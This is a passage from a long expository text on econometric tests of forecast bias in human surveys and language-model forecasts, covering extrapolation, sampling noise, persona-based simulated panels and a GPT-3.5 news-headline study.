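R₀ is the latest week's return, R₁ the return one week earlier, and so on. The weights w add up to one, and each week's weight is λ₂ times that of the week after it. λ₁ measures how strongly users respond to past returns, and λ₂ measures how slowly a return's effect on their forecasts declines. The estimates were about 34 for λ₁ and 0.55 for λ₂. The latest week therefore gets about 45% of the weight, and a return from four weeks earlier gets about 9% (0.55⁴) as much weight as the latest one. A stock that beat its rivals by 10 percentage points last week would rank about one and a half places higher.

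The pattern differed across users and between good and bad returns. Financial professionals had a λ₂ of 0.77, so they looked further back, and they responded less strongly overall. Bad returns influenced forecasts for longer than good ones, with a loss from four weeks earlier still having 45% of the weight of a fresh one. Of the 35 most active users, only one clearly bet against recent winners.

Da and colleagues then regressed the next week's returns on the scores separately for each week and averaged the slopes. Each extra point of score went with a return about 0.025 percentage points lower per day, or roughly 0.12 percentage points over a five-day week. Only the slope's sign has a clear meaning, because the scores are not forecasts in percent and there is therefore no reason to expect a slope of 1.

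Prices can also reverse for reasons unrelated to beliefs. An investor who has to sell quickly may push a price down for a few days before it recovers. Da and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because the stocks were mostly large and easy to trade, and the scores still predicted returns after they controlled for past returns. They also split each score into a part explained by past returns and a remainder. Both parts predicted lower returns, although the evidence for the remainder was weaker. Past returns explained only about 6% of the variation in scores, so extrapolation was probably not the users' only mistake.

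Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, also found that people favoured recent winners, although actual returns tended to reverse. They studied 1,283 contests and used only rankings from users who could have seen the latest week's returns. When they entered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in the contests, it favoured recent winners too.

### Experiments in which the right forecast is known

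With real stocks, economists have to estimate from history how returns behave. In an experiment they can decide it themselves. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, had a computer generate numbers by a simple rule:

next value = ρ × latest value + random shock

The persistence ρ determines how much of the latest value carries over to the next. At ρ = 0 each value is unrelated to the last, and at ρ = 1 each value is the last one plus a random change. The best forecast of the next value is ρ times the latest one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six values of ρ between 0 and 1. Participants saw 40 past values and then made forecasts for 40 rounds, with a new value appearing each round.

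Regressing participants' forecasts on the latest value gives the persistence implied by those forecasts. The last two columns below show what this persistence means when the latest value is 40.

| True persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts | Best forecast | Participants' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | about 1 | 40 | about 40 |

People thus over-extrapolated most when the latest value was least useful for forecasting. Stock returns have low persistence, so these results suggest that people will forecast them badly. This over-extrapolation would be hard to detect with the error-on-revision regression. At ρ = 0, a rational forecaster always predicts the average and never revises, so people who are close to rational make hardly any revisions to measure.

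Afrouzi and colleagues found the same over-reaction among MIT students who understood this type of process. They also found that over-reaction was stronger in forecasts further ahead. They think people judge the long-run average of a series partly from its latest value, because using older values takes effort. In support of this, over-reaction shrank when the researchers drew a red line at zero on the screen, or made participants click on the value from ten rounds earlier before forecasting.

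Participants still had to estimate ρ from a limited number of values, and even a careful person could get it wrong. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, removed this source of error by telling their participants the exact rule, including ρ, but the participants still over-reacted. When they had only past values, they over-reacted more at ρ = 0 than at ρ = 0.6.

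This is hard to reconcile with the diagnostic expectations that Bordalo and colleagues proposed. At ρ = 0 the latest value contains no news about the next one, so a forecaster who only exaggerates news would have nothing to exaggerate. Duffy and colleagues conclude that most people overestimated the persistence. In another version of the experiment, they gave each person a noisy private signal. Individuals over-reacted about equally at both levels of persistence, while their consensus forecast under-reacted. Bordalo and colleagues found the same difference between individuals and the consensus in surveys of professional forecasters.

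### Long records that contain little evidence

Outside the laboratory, a return regression can have hundreds of observations and still depend on only a few events. Greenwood and Shleifer match monthly expectations with returns over the following 12 or 36 months, so their observations overlap even more than the errors from a quarterly survey. The crash of October 2008 affects the one-year returns that follow 12 monthly surveys and the three-year returns that follow 36.

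The Gallup poll ran for about 15 years, which is only enough for five separate three-year periods. The three-year regression has 124 observations because its periods overlap. Greenwood and Shleifer use the standard Newey-West correction, which estimates how closely neighbouring residuals are related and usually widens the margin of error. But the correction makes this estimate from the same few periods, so the Gallup slope of −7.5 is less certain than its t-statistic of −4.9 suggests.

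Two unusual episodes probably also have a large influence on the Gallup result. Investors were most optimistic in January 2000, shortly before a long fall in share prices, and least optimistic in February 2009, a month before the market hit bottom. The newsletters are better evidence because they go back to 1963 and their slopes are significantly negative at both horizons.

Slow-moving predictors cause a separate problem. The dividend–price ratio changes so gradually that the correlation between one month's value and the next is 0.98. In any limited record, a ratio above the record's average has to fall at some point, or the average would be higher. It usually falls because prices rise, so a high ratio tends to precede high returns within the record, even if it had no predictive value for investors, who did not know what the average would turn out to be.

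For survey expectations, the same problem makes b too low. Expectations rise when the market rises, so optimism tends to fall back to its average when returns are poor. That could exaggerate the result that Greenwood and Shleifer report. They corrected for this and found that it made almost no difference, because expectations follow recent returns and change much faster than the dividend–price ratio. Noise in the surveys has the opposite effect, pulling the slopes towards zero.

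The second step is less secure than the third. In Greenwood and Shleifer's data, the dividend–price ratio predicts the next year's return with a t-statistic of only 1.4. A measure based on consumer spending relative to wealth predicts returns better, but it is almost uncorrelated with the expectations of Gallup's investors or the CFOs. Rational expectations would require the surveys to match the statistical measures, and they clearly don't, but whether they move in the opposite direction depends on the measure.

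### Do people mean what they tell surveys?

Economists turned to surveys partly because prices alone can't reveal beliefs. Share prices may be high because investors are too optimistic or because they have become more willing to take risks, and data on prices and payoffs cannot separate the two. Bybee (2023) cites this problem in *The Ghost in the Machine*, which also applies Greenwood and Shleifer's tests to expectations generated by GPT-3.5.

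Survey answers help only if they reflect what people believe. The economist Owen Lamont ranked such data barely above anecdotes, and John Cochrane warned that answers depend on wording and interpretation. Cochrane also suggested that respondents' attitudes to risk might affect their answers. Someone who dreads losing money in a recession could give that outcome extra weight and report a lower return than they actually expect on average.

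Greenwood and Shleifer reply that people who adjusted fully for risk in this way would all report the interest rate on safe assets. Gallup answers, converted into percentages, ranged from 3.9% to 14.3%. This rules out full adjustment, though some respondents could still be adjusting their answers slightly.

People also act on the expectations they report. More money flows into stock funds when expectations are high, with a correlation of about 0.7 for both Gallup's investors and the CFOs, but only 0.2 for the newsletters. The surveys' results also mostly agree, which would be unlikely if the answers were pure noise.

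Mood is harder to rule out. A cheerful investor may buy shares and also report a high expected return without having thought much about the number. Between 1998 and 2000, Gallup also asked investors for the lowest return they would accept. The answers averaged 1.7 points below the return they expected, which Greenwood and Shleifer take as a sign that people understood the questions. But the two series had a correlation of 0.87 over only 14 monthly readings, and a general mood affecting both answers would also produce a high correlation.

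Even sincere answers may not represent the whole market, because every buyer needs a seller. Companies seem to be among the sellers, since more of them went public in months when Gallup's investors were optimistic. Whether the answers represent the whole market matters a great deal for theories of how prices form. It matters much less to someone deciding whether to rely on the reported number, because a forecast with a negative b points in the wrong direction whether it came from belief, caution or mood.

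## What does random sampling do to the tests?

Economists designed these tests for surveys in which each person gives one answer and researchers can track that person from one survey to the next. Neither is true of a language model, so researchers must first decide what counts as the respondent, the forecast and the revision.

### Respondents, forecasts and revisions

The closest thing to a respondent is a model with a prompt template, the wording that stays the same while the date and the news change. The forecast can be a single draw or the average of many draws. The two can give quite different test results, so a study has to report which it used.

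Revisions need more care because separate calls to a model have no memory. A panelist who raises an unemployment forecast in May has usually changed their mind since February, but a model's answer in May does not depend on its answer in February. A revision exists only because the researcher subtracts one answer from the other. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, calculated revisions this way when they repeated the experiment of Afrouzi and colleagues with Qwen3-32B, a model whose parameters anyone can download. In each round they gave the model the latest 40 values of a series and asked it to forecast the next two. They then compared the forecast for the next value with the forecast for the same value from the round before. Unlike the people in the original experiment, Qwen had no access to its earlier forecasts.

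Some researchers show the model its earlier forecasts. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) also repeats the experiment of Afrouzi and colleagues, but as one continuing conversation, so the earlier forecasts stay in view. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, play individual chief financial officers, and listed its earlier forecasts for the same executive in the prompt. Including past forecasts makes the test more like a real panel, but it also changes what the researcher is testing. A model that stays near a number because the number is in the prompt will seem to under-react, even if it would respond fully to the same news in a fresh call. The right design depends on whether users will ask for forecasts in one long conversation or start a new one each time.

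An average of many draws resembles a consensus forecast, but private information can't explain a positive b in it, because all the draws use the same prompt. It could explain one if different calls received different information. Bybee's monthly series, for example, combines answers that are each based on a single headline. Each answer could be suitably cautious given its one headline, while the series moves too little given all 300 headlines.

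### How noise imitates over-reaction

Suppose a researcher asks about the same outcome x at two dates, with one draw each time. Each forecast is the average answer that the model would give to that prompt over very many draws, plus sampling noise:

earlier forecast = A₁ + e₁

later forecast = A₂ + e₂

The noise terms e₁ and e₂ average zero, have variance s, and are unrelated to each other and to the outcome. The revision and the error are then

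revision = (A₂ − A₁) + e₂ − e₁

error = (x − A₂) − e₂

The later noise e₂ appears in both lines with opposite signs, so it imitates over-reaction, just as a recording mistake in a survey does.

The slope of a regression is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the one on the right-hand side. Let V be the variance of the true revision, A₂ − A₁. If the average answers are rational, x − A₂ has nothing to do with A₂ − A₁, so the only covariance comes from e₂ and equals −s. The variance of the measured revision is V + 2s. The slope is therefore

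b = −s / (V + 2s)

With V = 1 and s = 0.25, b is −0.25/1.5, or about −0.17. In a long record this would be statistically significant, even though the model's average answer is correct. If the researcher averages ten draws at each date, the noise variance falls to 0.025 and b shrinks toward zero, to about −0.02.

Noise can also hide under-reaction. If the true slope is 0.3, the covariance is 0.3V − s. With V = 1 and s = 0.25, the measured slope is (0.3 − 0.25)/1.5, or about 0.03, and a researcher would probably conclude that the model handles news correctly. If s were above 0.3, the measured slope would be negative and the model would appear to over-react.

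The distortion is largest when a rational forecaster would revise little. As V shrinks towards zero, b approaches −0.5, however small the noise. This affects the experiment of Afrouzi and colleagues, where a rational forecaster never revises if the persistence ρ is zero. Gao and colleagues estimated a slope of −0.456 for Qwen at ρ = 0, weakening steadily to −0.260 at ρ = 1, and interpreted this as over-reaction that is strongest for the least persistent series, as in people. Noise alone would produce the same ordering, because the shocks have a standard deviation of 20, which gives a rational forecaster's revisions a variance of 400ρ², so the distortion fades as ρ rises. But to produce −0.260 at ρ = 1, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 15, nearly as large as that of the shocks. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so random sampling can't have added that much.

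Temperature zero has its own drawback, because it gives the model's most likely answer instead of its average one. Suppose a model answers 2% with probability 0.40, 4% with probability 0.30 and 5% with probability 0.30. The average of many draws is 3.5%, but the answer at temperature zero is 2%. If mildly inflationary news changes the probabilities to 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30, the average rises only to about 3.6%, while the answer at temperature zero jumps to 4%. Such jumps can affect the regression in much the same way as sampling noise, and repeating the call doesn't reveal them, because nearly every call gives the same answer. The answers can still differ occasionally because, as Gao and colleagues explain, the number of requests a graphics processor handles at once affects the order in which it adds numbers, and the tiny rounding differences sometimes change which token is most likely.

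Noise does less harm in regressions where the forecast appears on only one side. In the first step of the extrapolation test, the forecast is the dependent variable, so noise widens the margin of error but leaves the slope correct on average. In the return predictability test, the forecast is on the right-hand side, and noise pulls the slope towards zero. If a perfect forecaster's forecasts have a variance of 1, noise with a variance of 0.25 lowers the slope from 1 to 0.8. The lower slope could be mistaken for mild exaggeration in the forecasts, but this noise can't turn a positive slope negative. Noise also biases tests that compare successive beliefs before the outcome is known, because every new draw adds movement that no news caused.

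### How large the noise is

Several studies have measured the noise by repeating identical requests. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran its system five times on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With GPT-5.4, the standard deviation of the five probabilities for a question averaged 0.041 and was below 0.10 for about 95% of questions. The paper calls these forecasts highly stable, which is fair if the aim is a usable probability.

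The noise has to be small compared with the revisions to keep the bias in the error-on-revision regression small. If news typically moves the model's average probability by 0.10, noise of 0.041 gives a rational forecaster a slope of about −0.13. If news typically moves it by only 0.03, as it might in a day on a slow-moving question, the slope is about −0.39. A researcher who shortens the gap between forecasts to collect more revisions will also increase the bias.

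Averaging doesn't always remove as much noise as expected. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, which searched a collection of news articles, summarised what it found and made five forecasts. The researchers took the median of the five. When they reran the whole procedure with different random seeds, the median still moved by 0.06 on average, and 12% of the forecasts flipped. One likely reason is that the five forecasts share the same search queries and summaries, which the model also writes, so any randomness in those earlier steps remains after averaging. To remove it, a researcher has to repeat the entire procedure.

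Graham and colleagues called a language model three times for each of 6,075 survey responses, asking it to rate the executive's optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The standard deviation between calls averaged 2.2 points. Differences between survey responses accounted for about 96% of the variance in the scores, and differences between calls accounted for the other 4%. Averaging the three calls reduced the noise to 1.5%. These shares apply to the level of optimism, which varies widely between executives and over two decades. Changes in one executive's score from one quarter to the next are probably smaller, in which case noise would make up a larger share of them.

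### Averaging and instrumenting

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the total variance of a model's results into the variance of its average result from question to question and the average variance among draws for the same question. Averaging K independent draws divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged. With s = 0.25, noise adds 0.25 to the mean squared error of a single draw, 0.05 with five draws and 0.025 with ten, so the first few extra draws bring most of the benefit. This fits the finding in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) that going from one draw to five or ten generally made a model's forecasts noticeably more accurate. The best results came from medians, which are less sensitive than means to occasional extreme answers.

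Averaging draws of the later forecast helps the regression most, because only that forecast's noise enters both the error and the revision. In the example with V = 1 and s = 0.25, averaging ten draws of the later forecast alone moves the slope from −0.17 to −0.02. Averaging only the earlier forecast moves it slightly further from zero, to −0.20, because this reduces the variance of the revision without changing the misleading covariance between the error and the revision.

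Even many draws leave some bias. A researcher can remove it with as few as two draws per prompt by splitting them into two independent sets. The simplest version calculates the error from one set and the revision from the other. The error and the revision then share no noise, so a rational forecaster has a slope of zero. A true slope of 0.3 still shrinks to 0.3/1.5 = 0.2 because the revision contains noise.

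Economists deal with the shrinkage by using an instrument, a second variable that moves with the true revision but shares none of its noise. Here the instrument is the revision from the other set of draws. The slope is

b = covariance(error from set 1, revision from set 2) / covariance(revision from set 1, revision from set 2)

The two sets have only the true revision in common, so the denominator is V. The numerator is the true slope times V, and dividing one by the other gives the true slope. The researcher can then swap the two sets and average the results. For V = 1 and s = 0.25, the methods compare as follows:

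| Method | Rational forecaster | True slope of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One draw at each date | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| Ten draws averaged at each date | −0.02 | 0.26 |
| Error and revision from separate draws | 0 | 0.20 |
| Revision instrumented with separate draws | 0 | 0.30 |

The estimates approach these values in a long record. In a short one, the instrument works badly if the true revisions are tiny, because the denominator is then close to zero and the estimate can vary widely. For a rational forecaster at ρ = 0, the true revisions would be zero, so there would be nothing to estimate. In such cases it is better to regress the forecast on the latest value, as Afrouzi and colleagues also did.

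### Wording and shared errors

Both remedies rely on the noise being independent from draw to draw. A model may also respond to incidental features of a prompt, such as the order of the news items or an unusual phrase, and every draw from that prompt will share the effect. If the template shifts every answer by the same amount, the shift cancels in the revision and changes only the constant a. If the effect differs from one prompt to the next, it acts as noise that averaging more draws cannot remove. If this noise has a variance of 0.1, a rational forecaster with V = 1 has a slope of −0.1/1.2, or about −0.08, even with infinitely many draws. Using the other set of draws as an instrument gives the same slope.

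A researcher can reduce this problem by writing several versions of each prompt with the same meaning and using different versions for the two sets of draws. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) uses language models to simulate disagreement after the European Central Bank's press conferences. Its framework estimates how much the results vary between draws, between equivalent prompts and between models by changing one while keeping the other two fixed. A study that reports only the variation between draws could make its forecasts look more reliable than they are.

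Switching models may not help if they make the same mistakes. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), four models estimated US economic indicators before their official release. The researchers found that the models' errors on headline inflation were mostly shared. These errors were avoidable, since the consensus of professional forecasters came within 0.1 percentage points of the published consumer price figure in four months out of five. Averaging the four models' estimates would not have removed the shared part of the error.

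In a test for bias, an error shared by all the draws should remain, because it may be the bias being tested for. The danger is in treating agreement between draws as evidence of accuracy. Extra draws also don't add outcomes. A thousand forecasts of one quarter's inflation are all scored against the same figure, so the record still covers only one quarter.

### When noise counts as a defect

Whether noise should count against a model depends on how people use its answers. An institution that averages fifty draws removes most of the noise before acting on the forecast. For that institution, a slope of −0.17 estimated from single draws is an artefact of the test, and the researcher should rerun the regression on averages.

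Most people ask a model only once for each forecast. Suppose an investor asks a chatbot for an inflation forecast, asks again in a fresh conversation after new data, and gets an answer one point higher. With V = 1 and s = 0.25, the new answer will on average be 0.17 points too high, even though the model's average answer is right. The slope correctly describes the forecasts this investor receives, and reducing each revision by a sixth would improve them. The noise also adds as much to the mean squared error as a constant bias of half a point would. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, use two imaginary people to illustrate that bias and noise both make forecasts less accurate. Alice is biased because she always expects to win the lottery, while Bob's forecasts are noisy because his view of the economy depends on whether his football team won.

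Telling the investor that the model over-reacts to news would still be misleading, because it suggests the wrong remedy. If a model over-reacts, every draw tends to move too far, so the user should shrink the revisions, and averaging more draws won't help. If it is merely noisy, the user should average more draws, and shrinking the revisions of that average would make a good forecast worse. The two corrections can differ even more when noise hides under-reaction. In the example with a true slope of 0.3, someone using single draws should leave the forecast almost unchanged, while someone averaging ten draws should enlarge each revision by about a quarter. Researchers can tell over-reaction from noise by reporting the slope for both single draws and averages.

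### Noise in human surveys

People's forecasts contain noise too, but economists can't measure it by asking a panelist the same question ten times, since the panelist would remember the first answer. Juodis and Kučinskas instead estimated it from inflation forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2019. They assumed that a few common factors, such as news about oil prices or a general change of mood, drive everyone's forecasts, though each panelist may react differently. They estimated how each panelist usually reacts from that person's forecasts over time, and counted the rest as noise.

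The noise had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on the forecast horizon and the number of factors. At the middle of that range, noise would make up about a quarter of the variance in a typical panelist's forecasts over time. Noise accounted for 10% to 30% of individuals' mean squared error. Averaging it away accounted for 20% to 60% of the consensus forecast's advantage over individuals.

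Juodis and Kučinskas also derived the distortion in the error-on-revision regression. Their formula for a rational forecaster is

b = −s(1 − φ) / (variance of measured revisions)

where φ is the correlation between the noise in one forecast and the noise in the next. With φ = 0, this is the same as the formula for independent draws. If a panelist remembers an odd answer and stays near it, φ is positive and the distortion is smaller. The same may apply to a model that has its earlier answers in the prompt. With φ = 0.8, the slope in the example would be about −0.05 instead of −0.17.

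They then asked how much noise it would take to produce the negative slopes of individual forecasters if everyone were in fact rational:

| Quarters ahead | b, consensus | b, individuals | Noise needed (standard deviation) | Noise estimated (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | −0.36 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.35 | −0.34 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.84 | −0.33 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.15 | −0.32 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

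The individual slopes are more negative than the 0.18 that Bordalo and colleagues found for the same price index, probably in part because they used inflation over a whole year, and quarterly rates are more erratic. At the three shorter horizons, the estimated noise alone would be enough to explain the slopes. Juodis and Kučinskas still consider the evidence of over-reaction robust, because nearly all the noise would have to be measurement error to overturn it, and some of the noise surely has other causes.

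Noise from a private signal does not bias the regression, because a rational forecaster has already allowed for it. In the earlier example with private signals, individual forecasts differed by a full point and the individual b was still zero. Bias comes only from noise that the forecaster has not allowed for, such as a typing error or a careless reading of the question. Economists can't tell from survey answers alone how much of the noise is of this kind. Sampling noise in a language model is always of this kind, because the software adds it when picking the tokens.

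This complicates any comparison between models and people. If both have a slope of −0.3, each slope may come from over-reaction or from noise, and the cause may differ between them. Averaging the model's draws removes the noise from its forecasts but leaves it in the human ones, so the comparison is still unfair. A researcher who wants to know whether a model resembles individual people should report its results with and without averaging, and allow for the human slope being partly noise.

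### Whether personas restore a panel

Researchers have tried to recreate a survey panel by giving each call a persona, a description of the person the model should imitate. If personas worked, each would have its own lasting outlook, and they would differ by more than sampling noise.

*Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2025) based its personas on the real panel. The Philadelphia Fed keeps individual forecasts anonymous but thanks many panelists by name, so the researchers could look up their degrees, employers, job titles and countries of origin. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, filled in the survey for each persona and quarter from 1999 to 2023, at a temperature of 1. The prompt also covered each panelist's social media presence. It included the latest economic data and the median forecasts from the previous survey, which were the same for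 every persona.

The simulated medians followed the human ones closely and were often more accurate. The distributions of individual forecasts matched less reliably, nearly coinciding in some quarters but differing clearly in others, as with inflation forecasts during the 2008 financial crisis. Graham and colleagues note that the simulated forecasts are visibly more concentrated than the human ones in most of the quarters and variables shown.

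The personal details also contributed little to accuracy. When Hansen and colleagues replaced the personas with a generic forecaster, the average error stayed about the same for most variables, and the change was usually not statistically significant. Removing both the economic data and the past medians raised the error for real GDP by 53% four quarters ahead and by more than 700% for the current quarter. The forecasts therefore depended mainly on what all the personas had in common. The past medians also complicate the error-on-revision regression. The human consensus tends to under-react, so a model that stays close to last quarter's consensus may do so too, and the slope would then partly measure the human panel's under-reaction.

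In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) used many more personas: 2,368 descriptions of people with economic expertise, taken from a public collection. They had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters with these personas, and compared the results with 100 runs that had no persona. The personas did not measurably improve accuracy, and their forecasts differed very little. For inflation in the next calendar year, the forecasts in a typical round had a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, against 0.24 for the human panel, and the middle half of them were identical.

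A small spread doesn't by itself prove that personas have no effect, since they could differ slightly but consistently. Rillo (2025), in *Representative Agents in Disguise*, tested for consistency using the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations, which interviews the same households for up to a year. Rillo took the age, sex, education, income and location of 200 real respondents and had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, answer for each of them in 13 monthly surveys. Most of the prompts also included a local news article from that month. Rillo then calculated how much of the variation in the answers depended on who was answering and how much on the month:

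| Share of variation explained by | Inflation, people | Inflation, model | House prices, people | House prices, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is answering | 47% | 6% | 52% | 3% |
| The month | 2% | 37% | 3% | 64% |

Real households tend to stay optimistic or pessimistic month after month, while the forecasts of the model's personas mostly move together. Rillo compares this to economic models with a single representative person. The first row understates the gap, because with only 13 answers each, some personas would have a higher average than others by chance. Even if the descriptions had no effect, who is answering would still account for about 5% of the variation in inflation forecasts and 3% in house-price forecasts, nearly as much as Rillo found. The second row is less comparable, because the human data cover more than eleven years and the simulation only thirteen months.

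The personas also failed to reproduce known differences between groups. Men in the real survey expected inflation to be 2.1 percentage points lower than women did, but the gap between male and female personas was only 0.2 points. Survey respondents with a college degree expected 3.6 points less inflation than those with no college education, but the personas showed no difference. Rillo got similar results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rillo also found that models mention later events they were told to ignore, but this doesn't explain the lack of disagreement, which persisted in months after Llama's knowledge cutoff.

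Graham and colleagues got much closer to a real panel by including each executive's earlier survey answers in the prompt. For executives with no earlier answers, the model's scores varied only 26% as much as the human ones within a quarter. With earlier answers, the figure rose to 90%. The model did more than repeat the last answer, since its scores helped to predict the executive's next answer even after the researchers controlled for the last one. But the lasting differences between these personas came mostly from the real executives' past answers. In a test on the same set of responses, those answers alone explained 31% of the variation in executives' optimism, while company details and web searches together explained about 10%.

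Such a panel can show whether a model predicts what a particular executive will say, but not whether the executive or the model under-reacts, because optimism on a scale from 0 to 100 has no outcome to compare it with. The researchers also asked for each company's expected revenue growth, which can be compared with actual growth. On that question, the model's forecasts explained only 7% of the variation in the executives' answers.

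## What do the tests show when a model forecasts from news?

In the most thorough study of this kind, Bybee tested whether GPT-3.5 makes the same errors as people when it forecasts from the news. Because OpenAI charges for every request, Bybee used a random sample of 300 *Wall Street Journal* articles from each month between 1984 and 2021. Each request paired one headline with one quantity, such as the consumer price index. The model answered "increase", "decrease" or "uncertain", along with a confidence and a magnitude between 0 and 1 and a short explanation. Bybee collected 120,000 to 136,000 answers for each of 14 quantities.

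For example, the model was given a headline from June 1989 about US companies gaining access to Japan's mobile phone market. It predicted that the S&P 500 would rise because American phone companies could grow, and that US consumer prices would fall because of stronger competition.

To get a monthly or quarterly series, Bybee computed a balance statistic:

balance = (increases − decreases) / (increases + decreases)

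The balance runs from −1 to +1 and leaves out the "uncertain" answers, which were the majority for every quantity. They made up 58% of answers about the S&P 500, 86% about consumer prices and 92% about housing starts. The balance for housing starts therefore uses only about 25 articles in a typical month. With so few, the random choice of articles alone gives it a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with about 0.09 for the S&P 500.

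### Stock-market expectations

Bybee averaged the model's answers about the S&P 500 over three months and compared them with two surveys. The correlation was 0.59 with the Duke survey of CFOs, over 76 quarters, and 0.35 with the poll of the American Association of Individual Investors, over 414 months. The average of the two, 0.47, is slightly above the 0.43 average that Greenwood and Shleifer found among human surveys, so the series built from headlines correlates with surveys about as well as they correlate with each other.

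Bybee then applied Greenwood and Shleifer's tests. The table shows correlations for the months or quarters in which each survey is available, with t-statistics in brackets.

| Correlation with | Model, investor-poll months | Investor poll | Model, CFO-survey quarters | CFO survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past 12-month return | 0.32 (2.8) | 0.17 (2.3) | 0.12 (1.4) | 0.08 (0.5) |
| Dividend–price ratio | −0.17 (−1.3) | −0.44 (−5.3) | −0.50 (−4.6) | −0.60 (−5.5) |
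| Consumer spending relative to wealth | 0.52 (4.0) | 0.08 (0.8) | 0.33 (2.2) | 0.11 (0.7) |

The evidence for return extrapolation, in the first row, depends on the sample. Over the longer record, which starts in 1987, the model's answers were clearly more optimistic after the market had risen. In the CFO sample, which starts in 2000, the correlation was 0.12 and could easily be due to chance. The CFOs' own correlation was no stronger, so the model resembles them in this respect, but neither series shows much sign of extrapolation.

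The other two rows compare expectations with statistical measures of expected return, which rational expectations should follow. Like the survey answers, the model's answers tended to fall when the dividend–price ratio rose. But they rose with the measure based on consumer spending, and in the longer sample they were significantly more correlated with it than the investor poll was. By that measure, the model's expectations look more rational than the investors' expectations.

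Bybee also regressed later returns on the answers, for horizons of up to three years. The slopes were negative for the model's answers and for both surveys, but positive for the statistical measures. The size of the model's slope has no clear meaning because the balance is not a return in percent. Its negative sign means that returns tended to be lower after the balance was high, which is a reason for caution about buying at those times. However, 38 years contain only about a dozen separate three-year periods, so the evidence at that horizon is limited.

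### Whose under-reaction?

For the economy, Bybee compared the model's answers with the consensus in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using the 13 variables that Coibion and Gorodnichenko had studied. The answers had a pooled correlation of only 0.07 with the level of the professionals' forecasts, but 0.26 with their revisions. The higher correlation with revisions makes sense because the model was prompted to say what a piece of news would change.

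Bybee tested for under-reaction, leaving out two government-spending variables for which the model's answers did not match the revisions. The pooled correlation between the professionals' forecast errors and the model's answers was 0.14, with a t-statistic of 2.39. The correlation between the professionals' errors and their own revisions was 0.12, with a t-statistic of only 1.31. The correlation with the model's answers was positive for nine of the 11 variables, but its t-statistic was above 2 only for industrial production, unemployment and the three-month Treasury rate.

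The regression relates the professionals' errors to the model's answers, which serve as the known quantity x. A positive correlation means that the professionals' consensus did not fully take in the news that the model picked up. The regression doesn't test for under-reaction in the model's own expectations, which is how *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (Bybee, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes the result. With a correlation of 0.14, the model's answers account for about 2% of the variation in the professionals' errors.

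The result would be the same for a model that under-reacts, one that over-reacts and one that gets everything right. Suppose some news should raise the inflation forecast by 0.4 points, and the professionals raise theirs by only 0.2. Three hypothetical models read the same news:

| Model's own revision | Model's own error | b, own errors on own revisions | Model's answer | Professionals' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
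| +0.2 | +0.2 | 1 | Increase | +0.2 |
| +0.4 | 0 | 0 | Increase | +0.2 |
| +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.5 | Increase | +0.2 |

All three models output "increase", and the professionals' error is positive each time. If bad news has the opposite effects, all three models' answers have the same positive correlation with the professionals' errors, although only the first model under-reacts.

The third column can't be computed from Bybee's data because an answer of "increase" doesn't specify how much or by when. If the balance for consumer prices is +0.2 in January and +0.3 in February, we can't tell what inflation rate the model expected in either month, or whether the two months' answers refer to the same period. Bybee acknowledges that the horizon is unknown, so he compares the answers with an average of the professionals' forecasts for the next one to four quarters.

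Converting the balance into percentages would not solve the problem. Greenwood and Shleifer converted the investor poll by relating it to Gallup's numerical forecasts. If a researcher related the model's balance to the professionals' revisions in the same way, the size of each converted revision would come from the professionals, and a test for under-reaction has to measure that size. Fitting the balance to actual outcomes would be no better, because the fitting would make the errors unrelated to the balance.

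*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) later applied the same kind of test to share prices. Models read each day's news about a company with all mention of prices removed. The researchers predicted in advance that price moves would tend to continue if the news explained them and reverse if it did not. They regressed a share's move from the next morning to the close of the fifth day on the model's reading of the news and on the original day's move. Neither prediction held up. The slope on the news was slightly negative, at −0.076 for one model and −0.044 for another, and the reversals were too weak to rule out chance. This test also measures other people's reactions, in this case investors', and uses the model to measure the news.

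### One article at a time

The model sees each article without the others from that month, a limitation that Bybee points out. This would complicate even a proper test, because the 300 calls resemble 300 forecasters with different private signals.

The formula for rational forecasters with private signals shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the outcome has a variance of 1 around the old forecast, and each article is a signal with a noise variance of 9. A rational reader of one article gives it a weight of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so the average forecast of 300 such readers moves only a tenth of the way to the outcome. A single reader of all 300 articles has a noise variance of only 9/300 = 0.03 and moves 97% of the way. The error-on-revision slope is about (1 − 0.1)/0.1 = 9 for the average of the separate readers, because most of their noise cancels out. The slope is zero for the single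 reader, as it is for any rational individual. Real articles repeat one another, so the true gap would be smaller.

The balance statistic then removes much of this caution because it excludes "uncertain" answers, which a careful reader of one weak signal would often give. A month with ten increases, two decreases and 288 uncertain answers has a balance of 0.67, the same as a month with 100 increases, 20 decreases and 180 uncertain answers. The series therefore keeps the direction of the news but loses most of the information about how strong it was.

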